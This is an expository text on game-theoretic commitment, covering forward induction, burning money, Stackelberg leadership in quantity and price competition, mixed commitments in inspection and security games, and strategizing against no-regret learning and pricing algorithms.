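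Unlike the incumbent's bond, Ann's sacrifice doesn't change what she will want to do later. It is closer to the sunk costs in Fearon's model, which show how much a government values a territory. But Bob already knows Ann's payoffs. Her giving up the 2 instead shows him which action she plans to take.

Ann and Bob each need some confidence in the other's reasoning. Bob should choose A only if he thinks the probability that Ann will choose it is at least 3/4. Ann should join only if she thinks the probability that Bob will choose A is at least 2/3.

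### Burning money

Now suppose that Ann has to take part in the project, but can first destroy 1.5 of her own payoff while Bob watches. Game theorists call this burning money. It seems pointless, but having the option can get her the outcome she prefers:

1. If Ann burned the money and chose B, she would end up with −0.5 at best. Without burning, she can't get less than 0. If Bob sees her burn it, he should therefore expect her to choose A, and choose A himself.
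2. Ann can therefore get 1.5 by burning the money and choosing A.
3. If she doesn't burn it and chooses B, she gets at most 1. So if Bob sees her keep the money, he should also expect A and choose A.

Ann keeps the money and gets 3. By this argument, the option to burn any amount between 1 and 2 would be enough.

Van Damme gave an example of this kind in 1989. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, found the idea independently and proved a general result for finite games. The result applies when only one player can burn money, that player prefers one outcome to all others, and the other player's unique best response leads to that outcome. If the first player can choose among many amounts to burn, in small enough steps, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves only the preferred outcome, with no money burned. A strategy is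 weakly dominated if another does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one.

Giving a player the option to burn one fixed amount isn't always enough to rule out the worse outcome. In one of their examples, both players get 90 if they coordinate on the better action, 72 if they coordinate on the worse one and 0 otherwise. Without burning, the first player can guarantee an average of 40 by randomizing. She would have to burn at least 32 to rule out the worse action after burning. But then she would get at most 58, less than the 72 she might get by keeping the money and choosing the worse action, so the argument can't rule out that choice.

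Giving Bob the same power undermines the result. Ben-Porath and Dekel found that if the players can burn money one after the other, the advantage goes to whoever does so last. Bob's power to burn can also undo the signal Ann sends by giving up her outside option. If she joins the project and Bob can then burn 1.5, he would do so only if he meant to choose B, so Ann would choose B too. Bob would get 1.5 instead of 1, and Ann would get 1. Expecting this, she works alone for 2.

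Hillas and Kohlberg object to repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. The result can depend on the order of deletion, and any fixed order relies on the assumption that players consider a strategy deleted late far more likely than one deleted early. This objection applies to the burning argument. If Ann is never going to burn the money, a bad plan for what to do if she does burn it does not lower Bob's payoff, yet the argument depends on his having a good one.

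### When forward and backward induction conflict

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to remain valid after the analyst deletes any strategy that is not a best reply to it. This requirement is a strong form of forward induction and can conflict with backward induction.

Van Damme shows the conflict in a short game based on one of Reny's. Ann can take $1 from a table or leave it. If she leaves it, the amount doubles and Bob can take $2. If he leaves that, Ann can take $4, or leave it and give both players $3. Whoever takes the money ends the game, and the other gets nothing. By backward induction, Ann would take the $4, so Bob would take the $2, and Ann therefore takes the $1 at the start.

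If Bob would take the $2, Ann's plan to leave the first dollar and later take the $4 is not a best reply, so the analyst may delete it. But once that plan is deleted, Bob must expect Ann to leave the $4 if she has left the first dollar. He then does better by leaving the $2 and getting $3, so Ann does better by leaving the first dollar. The deletion therefore reverses the prediction, even though Ann was not going to use the deleted plan.

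Kohlberg and Mertens responded by allowing a solution to be a set of equilibria. In this game, the set can consist of equilibria in which Ann takes the first dollar but Bob's plans differ. In one of these plans, Bob leaves the $2 a quarter of the time, which makes Ann indifferent between taking the dollar and waiting for the $4. The set must still contain a backward-induction equilibrium, but Bob may doubt Ann's rationality after she leaves the dollar. Mertens later found a definition that meets every requirement on van Damme's list, including versions of both forward and backward induction. But a set of equilibria gives a less definite account of what players would do after a surprise, which is what someone judging a threat wants to know.

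### Forward induction in the laboratory

Russell Cooper and colleagues tested outside options in the early 1990s with coordination games like Ann and Bob's. They expected the first player's preferred outcome to be common only if that player had given up an option good enough to reveal a plan. According to Sadanand and Tsakas, participants mostly reached that outcome even when the option was too poor to reveal anything or there was no option at all. Moving first seemed to help by itself, even though the second player couldn't see which action the first player had chosen.

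Moving first also helped in the market-entry experiment that Brandts, Cabrales and Charness report in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*. First the incumbent and then the entrant could commit in advance to part of the cost of capacity. The incumbent ended up with the monopoly three times as often as the entrant, although forward induction implies that the incumbent should give way to an entrant that has committed, because that entrant would stay in the market to avoid wasting the money. Neither side committed much in advance. Many participants apparently believed that the first mover was entitled to the market. An earlier version of the paper (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003) reported that experience did not change this belief.

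Evidence on burning money is mixed too. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found in 2005 that being able to burn money gave first movers a substantial advantage when participants played the game step by step, but not when they chose whole strategies from a table. Both versions offer the same strategies and payoffs, so the advantage seems to come more from moving first than from forward induction.

An experiment with 96 students in Wrocław separated the two effects. The students learned a coordination game from pictures before playing a version in which the first mover could burn a point. In a control version, the first mover still went first but didn't know which choice would burn the point, so burning it could not reveal a plan. First movers who could choose to burn the point did so in more than a third of rounds, and they got their preferred outcome more often than those in the control version.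 They also got it more often after burning the point than after keeping it. In theory, keeping the point should have worked just as well, so the students seem to have understood the signal better when the point was burned than when it was kept.

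## Stackelberg leadership: committing first to a quantity, a price or a random plan

In those experiments, moving first seemed to help even when the second player couldn't see what the first had done. If the second player can see the first move, and the first player can't change it, the move is itself a commitment and needs no bond or bet to back it up. The player who commits is the leader, and the one who observes the commitment and responds is the follower. These games are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed them in 1934. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can get by committing when the follower responds in its own best interest.

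### Committing to a quantity

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(24 − q − r). Its best reply is (24 − r)/2, and its profit is then the square of its output. If the firms choose at the same time, the only outputs that are best replies to each other are 8 and 8. The price is then 14, and each firm earns 64.

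One firm now commits to its output first, and the other sees that output before choosing its own. The leader knows that if it produces q, the follower will produce (24 − q)/2, so it can work out the result of each choice.

| Leader's output | Follower's reply | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 13 | 70 | 49 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 36 |
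| 14 | 5 | 11 | 70 | 25 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 16 |

The leader does best by producing 12, which earns it 72 and leaves the follower with 36. If the follower's output were fixed at 8, producing more than 8 would lower the leader's profit. But the follower cuts back by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces, so the price falls by only half as much as it otherwise would.

Once the follower has settled on 6, however, the leader's best reply is to cut its output from 12 to 9, which would raise the price to 15 and its own profit to 81. A follower that expected this cut would not settle for 6, and the only outputs that neither firm would want to revise are 8 and 8. A leader that can revise its output therefore earns 64, which is 8 less than it would earn if it were bound to 12. Announcing 12 doesn't bind the leader, so it needs something like Dixit's sunk capacity or a delivery contract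 that it can't cancel.

Both firms would like to lead, but if each commits to producing 12 units, expecting the other to follow, total output is 24, the price falls to 6, and neither makes a profit. Van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, call a fight over the leader's role a Stackelberg war.

### Committing to a price

Leadership is worth much less when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no costs. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 12 − 2p + p′ units. Its best reply is to charge 3 + p′/4, so when the firms choose at the same time, they both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

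A leader can do slightly better by charging more. If it charges p, the follower charges 3 + p/4, and the leader earns p(15 − 1.75p). The leader's best price is about 4.29, and the follower then charges about 4.07. The leader earns 32.14 and the follower 33.15, so both gain from the commitment, but the follower gains about eight times as much.

Van Damme and Hurkens give a short proof that the follower always does better than the leader when the firms are identical, and these numbers illustrate it. If the follower matched the leader's price of 4.29, both firms would earn 33.06. The follower instead undercuts, which raises its own profit to 33.15 and takes enough customers from the leader to reduce the leader's profit to 32.14. The leader still earns more than the 32 it would have earned by charging 4.

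The leader must again be unable to revise its price, because once the follower has set its own at 4.07, the leader would like to cut to about 4.02 and earn 32.29.

### Substitutes and complements

The two markets differ in how a firm responds when its rival becomes more aggressive, which means producing more or charging less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, call the firms' products strategic substitutes if aggression by one firm makes aggression less profitable at the margin for the other, and strategic complements if it makes it more profitable. In the quantity example, each unit the rival adds lowers the price at which a firm can sell its own next unit, so the firm cuts back. In the price example, a rival's price cut makes it worthwhile for the firm to cut its own price too. The products are strategic substitutes when ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is negative and strategic complements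 when it is positive, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two firms' quantities or prices. This derivative is −1 in the quantity example and +1 in the price example.

A quantity leader therefore commits to a high output, because its rival will respond by producing less, while a price leader commits to a high price, because its rival will respond by raising its own. Bulow and his co-authors point out that quantities and prices can each be either strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Quantities can be complements, for instance, when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage.

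Outside oligopoly it also matters whether one player's action helps or hurts the other. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, work out how this combines with the direction of the other player's response. When two people pay for a public good, each benefits from the other's contribution but gives less when the other gives more, so a leader does well by committing to give little. In an arms race between two hostile states, each state's spending hurts the other and prompts it to spend more. A leader would therefore commit to spending less, and the follower would be better off than if both had chosen at once.

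Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that under fairly general conditions the follower in a symmetric game gets either more than the leader or less than it would have got in simultaneous play. The price follower gets 33.15 to the leader's 32.14, while the quantity follower gets 36 instead of the 64 it would have got in simultaneous play.

These patterns can fail when the firms differ. Amir and Stepanova, in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, found that a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by leading on price than by following. A quantity leader can lose its advantage if it knows something about demand that the follower doesn't. In Gal-Or's *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (1987), the follower infers the size of the market from the leader's output, so the leader produces less to make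 demand look weak. The follower still works out what the leader knows, and in a wide range of cases it earns more than the leader.

So far one firm has moved first by assumption. In a model that Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky published in 1990, each firm first announces whether it will act early or late, and firms that pick the same time choose simultaneously. With the quantity payoffs, acting early is better whatever the rival does. It yields 64 instead of 36 if the rival acts early, and 72 instead of 64 if the rival acts late. Both firms therefore act early, and neither leads. With the price payoffs, each firm wants to act at a different time from its rival, so there are two pure equilibria, each with one leader. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it follows.

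Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm would accept the role of leader in a similar price game if one had lower costs. They used risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's test for which of two equilibria is safer when neither player knows which one the other expects. The low-cost firm gains less from following than its rival does, and waiting is riskier for it, so it becomes the price leader. This fits the old observation that an industry's price leader is often its largest firm, though the model has only two firms and linear demand.

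### Committing to a random plan

A leader can also make a mixed commitment, which means committing to choose among its actions with fixed, known probabilities. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) analyses mixed commitments for finite games in general. For example, an inspector must decide whether to inspect someone who may comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

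| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If the two choose simultaneously, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. The inspector would inspect someone who cheated, but someone who expected inspection would comply, and inspecting would then be pointless. In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector inspects one time in ten and the other person cheats one time in five. The inspector's average payoff is −2.

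Suppose the inspector can instead commit to an inspection rate that the other person knows. If the inspector always inspects, the person complies and the inspector's payoff is −1, which is better than −2. But inspecting with probability 1/10 is enough, because cheating then yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as complying. If the person complies at this rate, the inspector's payoff is −1/10.

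The inspector inspects as often as before, so the whole improvement comes from the other person's behaviour. Without commitment, an inspector facing someone who always complied would stop inspecting, so some cheating has to continue to make inspection worthwhile. A committed inspector keeps inspecting even people who comply. A tax office could make this commitment by publishing an audit rate and having a computer choose whom to audit at random.

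In another example, the quality game, a provider offers a high- or low-quality service, and a customer must decide whether to buy it before learning its quality. The provider's payoff is listed first.

| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality is better for the provider whatever the customer does, so the customer expects it and doesn't buy. Both get 1. If the provider can commit to high quality, the customer buys and the provider gets 2.

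The provider can do better still by committing to high quality with a probability of only 1/2. Buying then gives the customer an average of 1, the same as not buying. If the customer buys, the provider averages 5/2. High quality is a dominated action, meaning that another action is better for the provider whatever the customer does, so the provider never chooses it in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Committing to it with some probability helps here only because the customer responds to that probability.

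The customer must know the odds but not the outcome when deciding whether to buy. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a random plan is different from choosing a commitment at random. If the provider tossed a coin and showed the customer the result first, the customer would buy after heads and walk away after tails. The provider would average 1.5, less than it gets by committing to high quality.

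### Computing the best commitment

With two actions on each side, the best mixture is easy to find by hand. For larger games, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method in 2006. It uses linear programs, problems in which one maximizes a weighted sum of some variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers solve these quickly. The method goes through the follower's actions one at a time:

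1. Take one of the follower's actions, t.
2. Find the probabilities pₛ for the leader's actions s that maximize the leader's average payoff, Σₛ pₛ u_L(s, t), on the condition that t is a best reply: Σₛ pₛ u_F(s, t) ≥ Σₛ pₛ u_F(s, t′) for every other action t′. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1.
3. Do the same for every other action of the follower, skip any that can never be a best reply, and keep the solution that gives the leader the most.

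In the quality game, the provider solves two programs, one for each response by the customer. Let h be the probability of high quality. To get the customer to buy, the provider maximizes 2h + 3(1 − h), or 3 − h, subject to 2h ≥ 1. The best choice is the smallest h allowed, 1/2, which gives a payoff of 5/2. To get the customer not to buy, the provider maximizes 1 − h subject to 2h ≤ 1. The best choice is h = 0, which gives a payoff of 1. The first payoff is higher, so the provider commits to high quality with probability 1/2.

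Conitzer and Sandholm's method finds the leader's best mixture by solving one linear program for each action of the follower. Backward induction on a game tree would need a branch for every mixture the leader might commit to, and there are infinitely many. Even if probabilities were restricted to steps of 1 percent, the tree for a leader with ten actions would need over four trillion branches. Conitzer also notes that no comparably fast method was known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

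### When the follower is indifferent

In both examples, the best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between the reply the leader wants and one that is worse for the leader. If the odds of high quality are exactly even, the customer loses nothing by not buying, and the provider then averages 1/2 instead of 5/2. If the chance of inspection is exactly one in ten, the follower loses nothing by cheating, and the inspector then gets −9.6 instead of −0.1.

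Theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is partly a technical convenience. If the customer refused to buy when the provider offered high quality exactly half the time, the provider would have no best choice. A proposer in the ultimatum game has the same problem if money is finely divisible and the responder refuses zero. In practice, the provider can offer high quality 51 percent of the time, which makes buying strictly better for the customer and gives the provider an average payoff of 2.49. For almost all payoffs, a leader can use a similar adjustment to get as close as it likes to its payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

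Bulinski, White and Nguyen, in *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026), call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

This is because, as long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's average payoff changes at a constant rate as it shifts probability between its actions. In the quality game, each percentage point moved from high quality to low gains the provider 0.01. The leader so gains by shifting probability in the better direction until it reaches a pure action or the point where the follower would switch replies. A best mixture is therefore at a switching point, where the follower is indifferent. The commitment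 would be stable only if the leader were also indifferent between the follower's replies there. In one example from the paper, the follower wants to match the leader's action and switches when the leader plays each action with probability one half. The leader gets a or b from its first action, depending on the reply, and c or d from its second. It is indifferent at the switching point only if a + c = b + d, and payoffs drawn at random have zero probability of satisfying that exactly. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are always equally good for the leader.

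Moving slightly away from the switching point breaks ties, but followers may not notice a small gain. A customer offered a 51 percent chance of high quality, for example, gains only 0.02 by buying. If customers ignore differences smaller than δ, the provider has to raise the probability of high quality to (1 + δ)/2, which lowers its average payoff to 2.5 − δ/2. The inspector loses only 0.05 by raising the inspection rate from 10 to 15 percent, which makes cheating worse than complying by 5. Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for followers who may choose any reply that is nearly best, including the one that hurts the leader most.

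### Guarding an airport

Police who guard an airport face a problem much like the inspector's. They can't be everywhere, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing where to strike. Suppose one dog team has to protect two terminals. The defender loses 3 from an attack on terminal A when it is unguarded, and 1 from an attack on terminal B when it is unguarded. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and an attack on a guarded terminal achieves nothing. If the team is always at A, the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 1. If the team guards A on three-quarters of days, and nobody can predict which, the defender loses an average of 0.75 from an attack on either terminal.

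Los Angeles International Airport has used a system called ARMOR to make such plans. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes how ARMOR schedules checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshals Service has used a related system, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights. Other versions have planned Coast Guard patrols, ticket inspections on public transport and patrols against poachers. The fact that agencies adopted these systems suggests that the schedules were workable, but it is only weak evidence that they deter attackers, because attacks are rare.

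In the formal model, each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is attacked while guarded and one for each side if it is attacked while unguarded. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides' payoffs needn't be exact opposites, and in the deployed systems they aren't. The defender's payoff can therefore depend on how the attacker chooses between equally attractive targets. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender depending on the target. If a single patrol covers each target a third of the time, the attacker has no preference, but the defender's average payoff can be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on the attacker's choice.

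An attacker who has watched the patrols can choose a target by how often each one is guarded, without knowing the defender's aims. An attacker who doesn't watch, or can't spot guards in plain clothes, has to guess the plan, as in a simultaneous game, and the defender's best plan might then be different. Korzhyk and colleagues found a broad class of security games in which the defender doesn't have to know which kind of attacker it faces. If the attacker strikes one target, and any unit that can guard a group of targets could also guard just some of them, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender. Dog teams that each guard a single terminal meet the condition on units, but air marshals may not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back and so covers both flights. In simulated games that didn't meet this condition, the optimal commitment was still nearly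 always an equilibrium strategy, but it often wasn't once the attacker could strike several targets at once.

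## When a committed player does better than one who decides afresh

The quantity leader, the inspector and the service provider all gain by committing. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that if the leader in a two-player game can commit to any mixture of its actions, its Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

The proof is short if the follower always has a single best reply. Take any Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the simultaneous game, where x\* is the leader's strategy. If the leader commits to x\*, the follower's only best reply is y\*, so the leader gets its equilibrium payoff. It will choose a different commitment only if that gives it at least as much.

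In a mixed equilibrium, the follower is indifferent between several replies. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those replies, so some reply gives the leader at least that much. A follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour, as theorists usually assume, will choose such a reply.

### How large the gain can be

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the gain as the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to its payoff without it. In the quality game, the ratio is 2 if the provider commits to high quality and 2.5 if it commits to the best mixture.

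The ratio has no upper limit, even when each player has only two actions. Letchford (2013) proves this in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* with a game like the following, in which the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes up | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Leader goes down | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Going up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects it and goes left, and the leader gets 0.01. If the leader commits to going down, the follower goes right and the leader gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much. Moving 0.01 closer to 0 and 0.99 closer to 1 can make the ratio as large as you like.

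Committing to a mixed strategy can matter just as much. If the 0.99 in the table were 0.02, a leader that committed to always going down would get only 0.02. But the follower goes right as long as the leader goes down more than half the time, so a leader that commits to going down 51 percent of the time gets about 0.5.

These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the leader's payoffs changes nobody's behaviour, but it lowers one ratio from 99 to about 2. The games are also built to produce extreme results. In the duopoly examples, the leader increased its profit by an eighth by committing to a quantity and by less than half a percent by committing to a price.

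In some games the gain has a limit. Suppose n drivers choose routes, and the time each road takes is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Letchford shows that commitment can divide the leader's travel time by as much as n, but no more. Without commitment, the leader can still take the route that would be fastest with no other drivers. Even if everyone else takes it too, the trip lasts at most n times as long as driving that route alone, and no commitment can make the trip faster than driving it alone.

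### When commitment adds nothing

Commitment benefits the leader only by changing what the follower does. If one of the follower's actions is strictly best whatever the leader does, the leader can't influence that choice. It can do no better than play its best reply to that action, which it would have done without committing.

Commitment adds nothing in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that a player whose opponent knows the probabilities of its moves can still guarantee itself its equilibrium payoff, but no more. In matching pennies, for example, a leader that commits to tossing its coin averages zero, as it would in equilibrium.

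### When commitment hurts

If the leader in matching pennies can commit only to a pure action, it loses every time, because the follower sees the action and responds to it. The leader gets −1 instead of the 0 it would expect in equilibrium if both players moved simultaneously. The proof above doesn't apply because the leader's equilibrium strategy is to randomize, and it can't commit to that.

Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee also fails when the leader faces more than one follower. Suppose a leader and two followers each show one side of a coin. If both followers match the leader, the leader loses 1, which the followers share. Otherwise nobody wins or loses.

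If all three choose at once, the leader loses at most 1/4 on average in any equilibrium. The followers gain nothing by both settling on heads, because a leader that expected this would show tails. If they each toss a coin, they both match the leader only a quarter of the time. But once the leader is bound to a coin toss, the followers only need to coordinate with each other. They can safely both show heads, and they match the leader half the time. The leader then loses 1/2 on average, and would lose more by committing to any other odds if the followers coordinate.

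Partial commitments can hurt even when there is only one follower. *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies a leader that can commit to a range of outputs but not to a single one. In one example, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². If the two firms choose at the same time, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader that could commit to any output would produce 1, drive the rival out and earn 0.4.

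Now suppose the leader has to choose publicly between two sets of outputs. The middle set contains outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3. The outer set contains outputs from 0 to 1/8 and all outputs above 1/3. Both firms then choose their outputs at the same time.

If the leader picks the middle set, it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. If it picks the outer set, both firms may produce 5/11 as before. But in another equilibrium, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8 and therefore produces 0.73. The leader's best response would be about 0.23, which the outer set excludes. Among the outputs it can still choose, 1/8 earns slightly more than anything above 1/3, so the follower's expectation is correct, and the leader earns only 0.024. A leader that expects this equilibrium picks the middle set and earns 0.081, about a third less than if it had never had to commit.

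Forward induction might help the leader in this case. A leader that gives up 0.081 to choose the outer set presumably expects the equilibrium worth 0.124, and the follower could infer this. But in another of the paper's examples, the leader gets less than its payoffs without commitment, and forward induction doesn't help because only one equilibrium can follow the choice the leader avoids.

The leader is safe if it can decline to commit, since it can then get at least its lowest no-commitment payoff. It is also safe if the sets are unbroken ranges that don't overlap. For instance, if the leader can only choose between producing less than 3/2 and at least 3/2, it picks the upper range. It produces 3/2, which is more than it would like, but the rival stays out and the leader earns 0.15.

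### Commitment against flexibility

So far we have assumed that the leader knows the payoffs when it commits. A leader that commits before it knows them gives up the chance to adapt to what it learns later.

In the earlier quantity duopoly, price minus unit cost was 24 minus total output. Now a number a, equally likely to be 33 or 15, takes the place of 24. Both firms learn a after the leader has had its chance to commit but before the follower chooses.

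If the leader commits to q, the follower produces (a − q)/2, and the leader earns q(a − q)/2. The leader's average profit is q(24 − q)/2, so the best commitment is still 12. If the leader waits, both firms learn a and choose simultaneously. Each then produces a/3 and earns a²/9.

| | Profit if a = 33 | Profit if a = 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader commits to 12 | 126 | 18 | 72 |
| Leader waits, and both choose at once | 121 | 25 | 73 |
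| Leader commits to produce a/2 | 136.1 | 28.1 | 82.1 |

Committing earns the leader 5 more than waiting in the large market and 7 less in the small one, so waiting is slightly better on average. In general, if a has mean m and standard deviation s, committing earns m²/8 and waiting earns (m² + s²)/9, as long as the follower always stays in the market. Waiting is better when s is more than about 35 percent of m. Here 35 percent of m is about 8.5, and s is 9.

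The last row of the table shows that the leader can keep both advantages if it commits to a rule instead of a number. Under this rule, the leader produces 16.5 in the large market and 7.5 in the small one, and the follower knows this in advance. Such a rule is harder to make binding than a fixed quantity because somebody has to verify the size of the market, and a leader that wants to produce less than the rule requires has a reason to claim that the market is small.

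### Playing against a learning algorithm

Many firms now leave repeated decisions, such as setting prices or bids, to algorithms that learn from experience. Such an algorithm is a re-optimizing player, because it keeps moving towards whatever seems most profitable.

Computer scientists often judge these algorithms by their regret, which is how much more an algorithm would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

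Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how well an opponent, which they call the optimizer, can do if it knows it faces a no-regret learner. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff by playing its best mixed commitment in every round, adjusted slightly to break ties. A learner that kept giving anything but the best reply would build up regret, so a no-regret learner must end up giving the best reply in nearly every round. The optimizer needs no bond or contract, because the learner responds to past play rather than to what it expects the optimizer to do next.

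The optimizer can do even better against some learners. Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, which means they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another. This is a version of the game that Deng and colleagues use, with the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Learner goes left | Learner goes middle | Learner goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
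| Optimizer goes up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer goes down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to go down while the learner goes right. But if the optimizer commits to going down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is the middle, so the optimizer's Stackelberg payoff is 0.

Suppose instead that the optimizer goes up for 500 rounds and then down for 500, and that the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. During the first half, the learner goes left and collects 50, while the optimizer gets nothing. After the switch, the learner loses 1 each round it goes left, so the total for left falls to zero after 50 rounds. The total for the middle was −500 at the switch and is still far below zero. The learner therefore goes right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimizer gets 2 a round. The optimizer's average over the whole game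 is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table gets smaller.

The learner has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But going to the middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it went right. Swap regret counts this missed opportunity, because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff, on average over a long game, against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum.

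A learner that protects itself in this way may still do worse than a player that commits. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied two players that both use no-swap-regret algorithms. They found that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player would gain substantially by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. In the inspection game, for example, two such learners would end up near the mixed equilibrium, which gives the inspector −2 instead of the roughly −0.1 it could get by committing.

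### What the optimizer has to know

To choose its commitment, the optimizer has to predict how the learner will respond, which requires knowing something about the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, showed that the optimizer can't always discover these payoffs by playing. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, the learner has some no-regret algorithm that keeps the optimizer well below its Stackelberg payoff in one of the two games. The optimizer can succeed if it knows enough about how the learner updates its choices. It then uses a small share of the rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs and commits for the rest, leaving a margin for error.

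An optimizer can need more time to work out how to play against a learner that is easier to exploit. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which an optimizer can find its Stackelberg strategy fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but against a mean-based learner the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Finding the most profitable sequence of moves is hard even for an optimizer that knows the game and the learner's algorithm. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best possible total payoff against a learner using multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners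 and showed that the problem stays hard even if the optimizer can randomize in each round. In zero-sum games, however, an optimizer can come close to the best possible total by playing its best reply to the learner's current mixture.

These hardness results concern the extra profit from manipulating a learner over time, and some cases, like the game above, are still easy. The Stackelberg payoff is much easier to secure. An optimizer that knows both sides' payoffs can compute its best commitment with Conitzer and Sandholm's linear programs and then repeat it.

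### Pricing algorithms as commitments

A firm that installs a pricing algorithm and leaves it running has committed to a rule for responding to its rivals. If the rule punishes price cuts, it can keep prices high, as threats do. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a proposal for regulators to favour types of algorithm that lead to competitive prices. No-swap-regret algorithms are an obvious candidate, because prices become competitive if every seller uses one.

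In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found that one seller using a no-regret algorithm is not enough to keep prices competitive. In their model, that seller installs its algorithm first, and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices end up well above the competitive level as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by choosing prices at random. This happens even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and ignores what the first one does, so it can't be making threats.

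For example, suppose buyers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition would push the price almost to zero. Instead, the second seller draws its price at random. For any p between 0.37 and 1, the chance that its price is above p is 0.37/p, and with the remaining probability it charges exactly 1. The first seller then earns about 0.37 from any price in that range, since a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. If the second seller adjusts the odds slightly, the first seller earns most by charging just below 1, and its algorithm learns to do so. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

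The second seller is in effect the leader, although it moved second, because its steady pricing works as a commitment to which the first seller's algorithm responds. Both earn far more than they would under competition, so neither has much reason to change. If one seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the other draws its prices from a suitable fixed distribution, their choices of algorithm can even be a Nash equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that prices in this simple market fall to the competitive level if both sellers instead use mean-based no-regret algorithms.

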